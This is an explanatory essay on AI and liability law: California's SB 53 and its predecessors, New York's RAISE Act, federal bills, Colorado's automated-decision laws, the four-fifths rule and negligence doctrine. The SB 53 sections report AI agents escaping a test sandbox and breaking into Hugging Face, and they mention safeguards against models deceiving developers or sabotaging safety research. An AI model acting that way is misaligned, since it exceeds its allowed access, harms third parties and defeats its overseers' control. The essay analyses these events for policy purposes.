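In August 2024 Wiener made concessions to critics in industry and universities. The final amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Opponents had complained that nobody could guarantee a model's safety, although the bill had stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The new standard concerned how carefully a company behaved rather than how sure it was. If the best available tests fail to detect a model's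 dangerous ability, its developer may have taken reasonable care without being able to give reasonable assurance. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes another concession, which limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and was not based on evidence about where AI was heading.

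SB 53 dropped the ban on dangerous models and relied on disclosure. At the July 2025 hearing, the committee and Wiener agreed to lower the casualty figure from 100 to 50, a change missing from the committee's summary of its main amendments. They also agreed to make companies report the first time a model crossed a danger threshold in their own safety plans. The amendments required yearly outside audits, starting only in 2030 because few qualified auditors existed, and exempted smaller developers, defined as those with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

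By September the bill was much weaker. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. The amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers. Companies no longer had to report crossing their own thresholds, and a model that escaped control would count as a reportable incident only if someone died or was injured, whereas the July version also counted property damage.

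The lower casualty figure made the law stricter only for disasters that kill or seriously injure between 51 and 100 people. Deleting "scheme, or course of conduct" and adding a condition on cyberattacks removed whole types of disaster from the law's definition, whatever their size. A company accused of the automated swindle described above could also cite the deletion as evidence that legislators meant to exclude a series of separate thefts.

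The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to the protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. They called the terms "inherently subjective" and asked for a bright line. They had a point, since an employee must judge whether the danger is specific and substantial as well as whether the risk is foreseeable and material. But the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and an honest, reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection. The employment chapter also has its own, broader definition of catastrophic risk in California *Labor Code section 1107*, which refers to any "foundation model". Employees can therefore be protected when they report a danger from a model too small to count as a frontier model.

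### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The California committee noted that penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

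Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the figure of 50 people. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but keeps the 72-hour deadline.

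The two states therefore use nearly the same words, which spares companies from working with two definitions. New York also took on California's unanswered questions about "material" and "single incident", which courts in the two states could answer differently.

### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

SB 53 lets each large developer set its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds appear in the developer's published plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". They don't have to include a probability or meet any minimum strictness. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to comply with its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it.

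This makes enforcement easier in one respect, because the state only has to prove that the company broke a promise, not that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. But it can also penalise the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests before each release and runs nine, while another promises two and runs both. Only the first has broken the law, even though it tested its model far more thoroughly.

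A company can also lower its own standards without anyone's approval, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Bad publicity may be the main deterrent. The July committee hoped that outside experts would check the companies' reports by testing models against the published thresholds. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued that without such a law companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law requires companies to disclose such changes but doesn't forbid them, and the maximum penalty for one violation amounts to no more than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

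### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, meaning that the company considered the coding model capable enough to help cause significant harm. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

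OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report released with the model had clarified the meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

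The disagreement is over whether the safeguards depend on one condition or two. If they depend on cyber capability alone, OpenAI's own classification of the model determines whether they apply. If they also depend on autonomy, OpenAI has to measure that too, and it acknowledged that it relied on indirect tests because it had no definitive way to do so. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's interpretation let it assume that its model lacked a capability it couldn't definitively measure, and someone must decide whether companies should instead assume that the capability is present.

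Good faith would only partly protect OpenAI. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so an honest misreading could still be a violation. The size of the penalty would depend on how serious the violation was. The state could also argue that adding a second condition was a material change, which OpenAI should have published in the framework with a justification. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it had clarified the wording before it needed the narrower interpretation.

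No court has settled the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The July 2025 version of the bill would probably have required OpenAI to notify the state simply because a model had reached "High" for the first time.

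### Why the July break-in was not reportable

When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, California officials had a much more serious event to consider. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Newsom's own officials said that the break-in did not trigger SB 53. The law requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

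- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a company loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

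Nobody reported a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth requires no injury, but it doesn't apply to an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than that. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company to escape its controls, and KQED notes that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment. The state could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply, but it would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and exploiting a flaw in its software is not obviously deception. The state would also have had to show a material increase in a material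 risk that the model would materially contribute to a disaster, with no number to define "material" in any of its three uses. The officials' conclusion was probably right because of these requirements and the lack of injuries, not because of the exclusion.

California would have had a better case under earlier drafts. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a critical failure of controls "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered any loss of control that damaged property, with no minimum amount. Hugging Face could have cited the cost of repairing its systems as evidence of damage, though a court might have doubted that unauthorised access to data was property damage. The European Union's reporting duty is broader than California's, and OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the break-in.

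OpenAI also disputed, or at least left unclear, where the models stood on its own scale. It had rated its GPT-5.6 model "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts thought the break-in might have reached the Critical threshold, while one suggested that it might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one giving an attacker control over a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if these events didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Whether the models reached Critical matters legally because a company can break SB 53 by ignoring its own safeguards, even when there is no incident to report.

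In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that tougher rules might also help the company by hindering competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, and none of them triggered the law.

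### What the Attorney General did

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November over the July break-in.

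The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which partly overlaps with what SB 53 forbids. But the older laws don't require a risk to 50 people or $1 billion of property. They also allow a court to order a company to change its practices, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

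Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the penalty for unfair competition at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, the state would need to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed giving more of these decisions to the federal government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

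| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

An official with the power to block a model would have to decide how much risk is too much. California avoided that question when it dropped SB 1047's ban. Nobody in government has to answer it if a company only has to publish its own assessment. A company whose model is blocked would probably challenge the decision in court, and under *Loper Bright* the court would not have to accept the official's reading of the statute.

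The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could matter most when there is little evidence about a model's risks, because it keeps the model off the market until the regulator is satisfied. If the regulator only had the power to block models, the model would stay on the market until the regulator acted, much as the limit on benzene exposure stayed at 10 ppm while OSHA gathered evidence. Two laws could therefore describe the level of risk in the same words and still produce opposite results for a model whose dangers nobody can yet estimate.

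The SAFE AI Act's liability rule depends less on predicting a catastrophe. If a company's model broke into another firm's computers without being told to, the company could be liable for that intrusion even if nobody could show that the model might ever kill 50 people. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which would require measuring capability as well as risk. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect after 18 months.

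## "Algorithmic discrimination" in Colorado and the four-fifths rule

In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to use "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law did not say how large a difference between groups would be too much, and it never took effect. US employment law has had a numerical threshold for this kind of discrimination, the four-fifths rule, since 1978, and courts have found faults with it over the decades.

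### A duty of care with a list of steps

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, decisions about matters such as employment, housing, credit, insurance and health care. It required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination, defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" extends the definition to tools that produce worse results for one group even if nobody designed them to discriminate.

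The act then listed specific duties. An employer using a hiring tool, for example, had to:

- run a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's AI framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent
- assess the tool's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial change
- tell applicants about the tool, and give those it helped to reject the reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal
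- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination

If the attorney general sued a company that had done all this, the court would presume the company had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. Only the attorney general could sue under the act. A separate defence protected companies that found and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise followed a recognised framework, but they had to prove they qualified.

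The presumption gave companies less protection than it seems to. Each step was itself a legal duty, so a company that skipped one broke the law however careful it had been. A company that completed every step could still lose, and the act did not specify what evidence would overturn the presumption. Suppose an employer's yearly assessment showed that its tool rejected qualified women twice as often as equally qualified men, and the employer filed the report and changed nothing. The attorney general could have argued that no careful employer would do that. If the tool had rejected women only 10% more often, nothing in the act would have settled whether the employer had to respond.

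The wording was also circular, because a company was presumed to have used reasonable care if it complied with "this section", and the section included the duty of reasonable care. A court would probably have read "this section" to mean the listed steps. The attorney general could have added requirements by regulation, including one specifying how much disparity a careful company may tolerate.

### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

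Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with "reservations", and within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor said they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, called it "really problematic". That month the legislature met in special session and moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, but changed nothing else. This history comes from xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April in a federal court in Colorado.

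The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later, a magistrate judge granted the parties' joint request to temporarily bar Weiser from enforcing the act. On 14 May, Polis signed a law replacing the act, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

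The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of reasonable care, the presumption and the yearly assessments. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when automated technology will "materially influence" an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation before suing. Existing state anti-discrimination law still applies to discrimination, with fault divided between the developer and the deployer.

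The attorney general may not be able to enforce the new duties when they begin. The April order also covers any replacement enacted in the same session. It protects conduct up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and xAI doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes its regulations. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such request by mid-November. As worded, the order isn't limited to xAI, so the state may be unable to penalize any company for violations committed over some weeks or months.

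Weiser's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise is not binding and that the office had not defined "egregious" or "intentional."

### How much vagueness mattered

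Vagueness was one of xAI's six constitutional claims. A law violates due process if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. xAI argued that "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" were "undefined and uncertain". It asked whether a single consumer's complaint would count as a "credible report" of discrimination, and pointed out that the attorney general would both write the regulations and decide whom to sue.

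xAI's attack on "reasonable care" is weak, because courts have applied those words in negligence cases for generations. xAI made a better point elsewhere in its complaint, arguing that a developer adjusting its model to reduce disparities could not know when it had done enough. If a tool selects women at 75% of the rate for men, the developer might raise that to 85% or 95% and still not know whether a court would be satisfied.

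The Justice Department argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups. In its complaint, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it warned that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Colorado could not easily have satisfied both xAI and the Justice Department, because an official ratio would have answered xAI's question but also given companies a demographic target, which the Justice Department said was unconstitutional.

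No court has ruled on either argument. Colorado's politicians mostly gave other reasons for changing the law. When Polis signed the 2024 act, he worried about its effect on the industry and about a patchwork of state rules. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* presented the replacement as protecting consumers without being "onerous". Vagueness probably added to the fear of high costs, since a company that doesn't know what a duty requires has to budget for the strictest reading. But the legislature removed the duty of care rather than defining it.

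### A presumption that counts against the company

The replacement also depends on a vague term, "materially influences." Technology materially influences a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold is much lower than California's, which is met only by technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

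This time the legislature expressly invited the attorney general to clarify the term through "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". His office published two alternative tests in August 2026. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), both presume material influence in certain circumstances, and they differ mainly in how easily a company can show that a human made an independent decision. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expects the presumption to apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

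The 2024 presumption protected companies that had completed the required documentation. The new one presumes that the law covers a company unless the company can show that its staff make their own judgments. This puts the burden of proof on the employer, which has evidence about how its recruiters work that a rejected applicant lacks.

One of the draft's conditions is that the technology's output is consistent with the final outcome. Consistency alone is poor evidence that the output influenced the outcome. Suppose a recruiter and a tool each judge correctly whether an applicant is qualified 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the recruiter never sees the tool's answer. The draft reduces this problem by also requiring other signs of influence, such as the tool having screened what the recruiter sees.

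### The four-fifths rule

Neither Colorado law specifies how large a difference between groups must be to count as evidence of discrimination. Federal employment law offers a figure. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately excludes one group, unless the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain when the agencies will suspect that a practice disproportionately excludes a group.

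The agencies divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below four-fifths, or 80%, is generally evidence of "adverse impact". It does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can still justify the test.

Courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference. The usual method expresses the gap in standard errors:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

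Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that chance was the cause. Courts soon applied this standard to hiring.

Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. The combined rate is 0.525, which gives a standard error of about 0.071. The gap of 0.15 is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. The table compares this employer with a much smaller one and a much larger one.

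| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Gap in standard errors | Four-fifths rule | Two-standard-error test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 2.1 | Fails | Fails |
| 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Fails | Passes |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | Passes | Fails |

The small employer has the same ratio as the first, but chance would often produce a gap that large among 40 people. Selecting two more women would have raised the ratio to 0.92. The large employer comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, but its gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it would have selected 200 more women at the men's rate.

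Most of the older cases concerned exams that a few hundred people took, but an AI screening tool can assess hundreds of thousands of applicants. At that scale, almost any difference between groups is statistically significant. A small business using the same tool might never have enough applicants for a difference to be significant. Popular products are therefore more likely to fail a significance test, just as they are more likely to exceed a limit on total harm.

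### How courts have handled the conflict

The 1978 guidelines address both kinds of disagreement by allowing agencies to disregard a low ratio based on small numbers, and to act on a ratio above 80% if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices wrote that the four-fifths rule had been no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts".

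Judges have generally preferred the statistical test for small samples. In *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985), the federal appeals court in Boston held that the four-fifths rule is inaccurate with little data, and that plaintiffs should show that chance is an unlikely explanation for the disparity. By that reasoning, the women rejected by the employer with 40 applicants would need more evidence.

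Courts have disagreed about how to treat large samples. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of black police officers and cadets failed a hair test for cocaine over eight years, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of their pass rates, 0.99, easily satisfied the four-fifths rule, but the gap was more than seven standard errors. The First Circuit held that this was enough to show a disparate impact, and declined to require that the difference also be large in practice.

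The federal appeals court in New York had taken a different view in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991). Black candidates passed a written police promotion exam at about 87% of the white rate, and the difference was statistically significant. The court still found no adverse impact from the exam, partly because the difference would not have been significant if two more black candidates had passed.

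*Jones* also shows a weakness in the ratio, which depends on whether it compares pass rates or failure rates. Black and white officers passed at almost identical rates, but black officers were more than four times as likely to fail. Because the guidelines use selection rates, the rule rarely flags a disparity in a process that nearly everyone passes, such as a fraud check or an identity check. A developer could choose whichever measure looks better, which is another form of risk hacking.

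Federal agencies' use of the four-fifths rule now also depends on politics. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

### New York City makes employers publish the ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, uses the same calculation. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before its use. The employer must also notify candidates and post the results, including the ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

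Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, if a tool's score is one of several factors, the tool is covered only if the score outweighs each of the other factors or can overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that description, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

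The city's enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law in its first two years. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about problems with hiring tools did not reach the right place.

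New York therefore had an exact formula but very few published ratios. The weak point was the vague phrase that determines who must do the calculation. Employers with poor ratios have the most to lose from publishing them, so they have the strongest reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover their tools. As a result, the published ratios are probably better than the unpublished ones. Colorado's draft presumption addresses this gap, because it would make the employer show that a tool did not influence the decision. But Colorado doesn't require anyone to publish a ratio. A law with both the presumption and a publication requirement would be harder to avoid than a law with only one of them.

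### Aiming at the number

Once a ratio of 0.80 counts as safe, companies have a reason to reach it in the easiest way. The employer that selected 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women could select three more women, which may be fair if the tool had underrated them. It could also reject four of the men it had selected, which raises the ratio to 0.80 without helping any women. Or it could advertise more widely and attract seven more men who have no chance of selection. That lowers the men's rate to about 56% and raises the ratio above 0.80, although the employer has selected the same people.

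A company can also pass by chance. If its tool's true selection rates are 60% for men and 45% for women, a sample of 100 men and 100 women will still show a ratio above 0.80 about one time in three. A company that can choose the best of five independent samples has roughly an 85% chance of finding one that passes. An audit rule therefore needs to fix the period and the data in advance, or the published figure will depend partly on how many samples the company tried.

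In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an acceptable ratio in final promotions is no defence to a disparity at an earlier step. Black candidates for promotion in a state agency had passed a written exam at 68% of the white rate. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 black candidates and 35 of the 259 white ones, so the black promotion rate was about 170% of the white rate. The Court rejected this "bottom line" defence because Title VII protects each individual, and promoting other black candidates does not make up for wrongly excluding someone through the exam.

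An employer can also break the law by trying to correct a low pass-rate ratio. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which black candidates passed at well under 80% of the white rate. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the city had racially discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted. The low ratio alone did not justify discarding the results. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that it had refused a better alternative. Congress had already banned employers from adjusting test scores or cutoffs by race or sex in 1991.

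These cases support part of the Justice Department's worry about Colorado, since a company under pressure to equalise outcomes may well adjust them by race or sex. But they do not show that measuring outcomes is a mistake. A developer who finds a poor ratio can look for the cause, such as a tool that penalises gaps in employment, and test whether that factor predicts job performance. If it doesn't, removing it for everyone improves the ratio without treating any applicant differently because of sex. The four-fifths rule works reasonably well as a signal that somebody should examine the tool, but badly as a pass mark, because an employer can reach 0.80 without making the tool any fairer.

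## "Reasonably foreseeable" harm in negligence and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Colorado's legislators dropped the "reasonable care" standard for AI, but American courts routinely apply the same standard in negligence suits, where people seek compensation for injuries that a careful person would have prevented. These suits often depend on whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm. OpenAI faced this question in 2026, when Florida, then eight more states, and finally California sued the company. California's suit concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the others concern what ChatGPT told its users.

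### How likely is "foreseeable"?

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. Judges consider foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty, and jurors consider it when deciding whether the defendant breached it. Foreseeability also limits which consequences of the breach the defendant has to pay for.

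Courts have not attached a percentage to "foreseeable," and California's Supreme Court has held that a harm can be foreseeable without being more probable than not. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver hit a man in a phone booth beside a busy road. The court said a harm need only be "likely enough in the setting of modern life" that a thoughtful person would allow for it. The chance that a car will hit a given phone booth is tiny, but a car had already hit a booth at that spot.

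The answer also depends on how one describes the harm. In a 2011 case about a truck driver who had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, the same court said that judges should describe the danger broadly when deciding whether a duty exists, as the risk that stopping there will cause a collision. Jurors then consider the details of the accident. California's SB 53 leaves open whether a company must foresee the type of disaster or the route to it. Negligence law gives a partial answer, since a defendant usually can't escape liability just because the exact sequence of events was a surprise.

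### The Hand formula

In 1947 the federal appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He proposed that an owner is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, as Jaeger explains in *The Hand Formula’s Unequal Inputs*, since few precautions remove a risk completely.

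Suppose a company stores medical records, and a theft would cost its customers $10 million. Monitoring its network would cost $300,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 1%. That reduction is worth 4% of $10 million, or $400,000 a year, which is more than the monitoring costs, so a company that doesn't monitor is negligent. A second safeguard would cost $200,000 and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, which is worth only $50,000, so the company may skip it.

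If the company's lawyers persuaded a jury to consider the two safeguards together, the company would seem to have been right to buy neither, because the pair costs $500,000 and saves $450,000. But the plaintiff normally chooses which missing precaution to complain about, and here would choose the monitoring.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Hand put no numbers into his own formula, and in 1940 he called the factors "practically not susceptible of any quantitative estimate". Richard Posner, the formula's best-known judicial supporter, noted in a 1987 case about an attack on a hotel guest that the parties usually don't give jurors the information they would need to apply it. According to a scholar whom Jaeger cites, judges refuse to give jurors instructions based on the formula, and jurors would often refuse to follow them.

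Some legal theorists reject the formula. Jaeger describes a rival view, drawn from Kant, that it is wrong to impose a "significant" risk on people who haven't accepted it, even if preventing the risk would cost more than the harm. Under this view, a company could not defend a 1 in 100 chance of exposing someone's medical records by showing that security was expensive. But the company would still need to know when a risk becomes significant, and Kantian theorists don't have a number for that either.

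### The same precaution before and after a flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski set out to measure hindsight bias in a negligence case. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city employed an operator during the months when ships used the river. It had to decide whether to pay one in winter too, to raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood.

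One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. A second group heard parallel evidence at a trial, where they also learned that the city had not hired anyone, that debris had dammed the river under the bridge in the first winter, and that the flood had damaged a bakery. They decided whether the city had been negligent. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and told them to consider other ways the winter could have turned out. All three groups received the same test, taken from the Hand formula, under which the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood was above 10%.

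Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of participants wanted the city to hire an operator before the flood, while 56.9% of those in the two trial groups said after it that the city should have hired one. Those shares correspond to 6 of 25 people and 29 of 51. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The trial groups also gave higher estimates of how probable the flood had been.

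The effect occurred even with a clear 10% threshold, because participants still had to estimate the probability themselves.

The experiment was small, and its groups differed in more than what they knew. One was deciding whether to spend public money, while the others were deciding whether to blame a city for a ruined bakery. Some increase in the estimate after a flood is also rational. If experts think the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, their average is 10%. After a flood in the first winter, the higher figure is nine times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to about 16%. The mistake is to assume that the city should have had the higher estimate before the flood.

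Other experiments had similar results. In a 1989 study cited by Kamin and Rachlinski, students and people called for jury service judged police searches that might have been illegal. They sympathised more with the person suing when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence, although what a search finds has no bearing on whether it was legal. In a 1996 experiment by LaBine and LaBine, people were more likely to call a therapist negligent if they learned that the patient had later become violent. In *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus*, the philosopher Markus Kneer reports three studies suggesting that the everyday idea of "reasonable" itself depends on how things turned out.

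Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found hindsight bias in US magistrate judges in 2001, although Hastie and Viscusi had found in 1998 that judges were less susceptible to it than jurors.

### What reduces the bias

Most remedies for hindsight bias fail. According to the research that Kamin and Rachlinski review, telling people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers or warning them about the bias does not help. Asking them to imagine other outcomes or restructuring the task has helped in some studies, but no known technique removes the bias completely.

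The special instruction in the flood experiment, which combined a warning with a request to imagine other outcomes, made no significant difference. But each trial group had only about 25 people, so the instruction would have had to lower the share finding the city negligent by roughly 27 percentage points to reach statistical significance. The experiment could have missed a smaller but still useful effect.

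Splitting a trial in two would help if the first jury could judge the precautions without knowing about the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that a court could arrange this, since jurors will guess why they are there. Other scholars propose making negligence harder to prove, lowering the standard of care or, at the extreme, granting immunity from liability. Those measures would also protect defendants who really were careless.

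The bias is unfair to some defendants, but it shouldn't make them overcautious. Imagine 1,000 cities that each face a 5% yearly chance of a $1 million flood and could prevent it for $100,000 a year. Under the Hand formula, all of them are right not to. About 50 will have a flood in a given year, and if juries behave like the participants in the experiment, about 28 of those will lose in court despite having made the correct decision. But even a city that expected to lose every case would expect to pay only $50,000 a year in damages, half the price of the precaution.

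This reassurance depends on damages matching the harm. If juries add large punitive sums, or a judge orders the defendant to take the precaution, hindsight can force people to spend more on safety than it is worth.

### What people mean by "reasonable"

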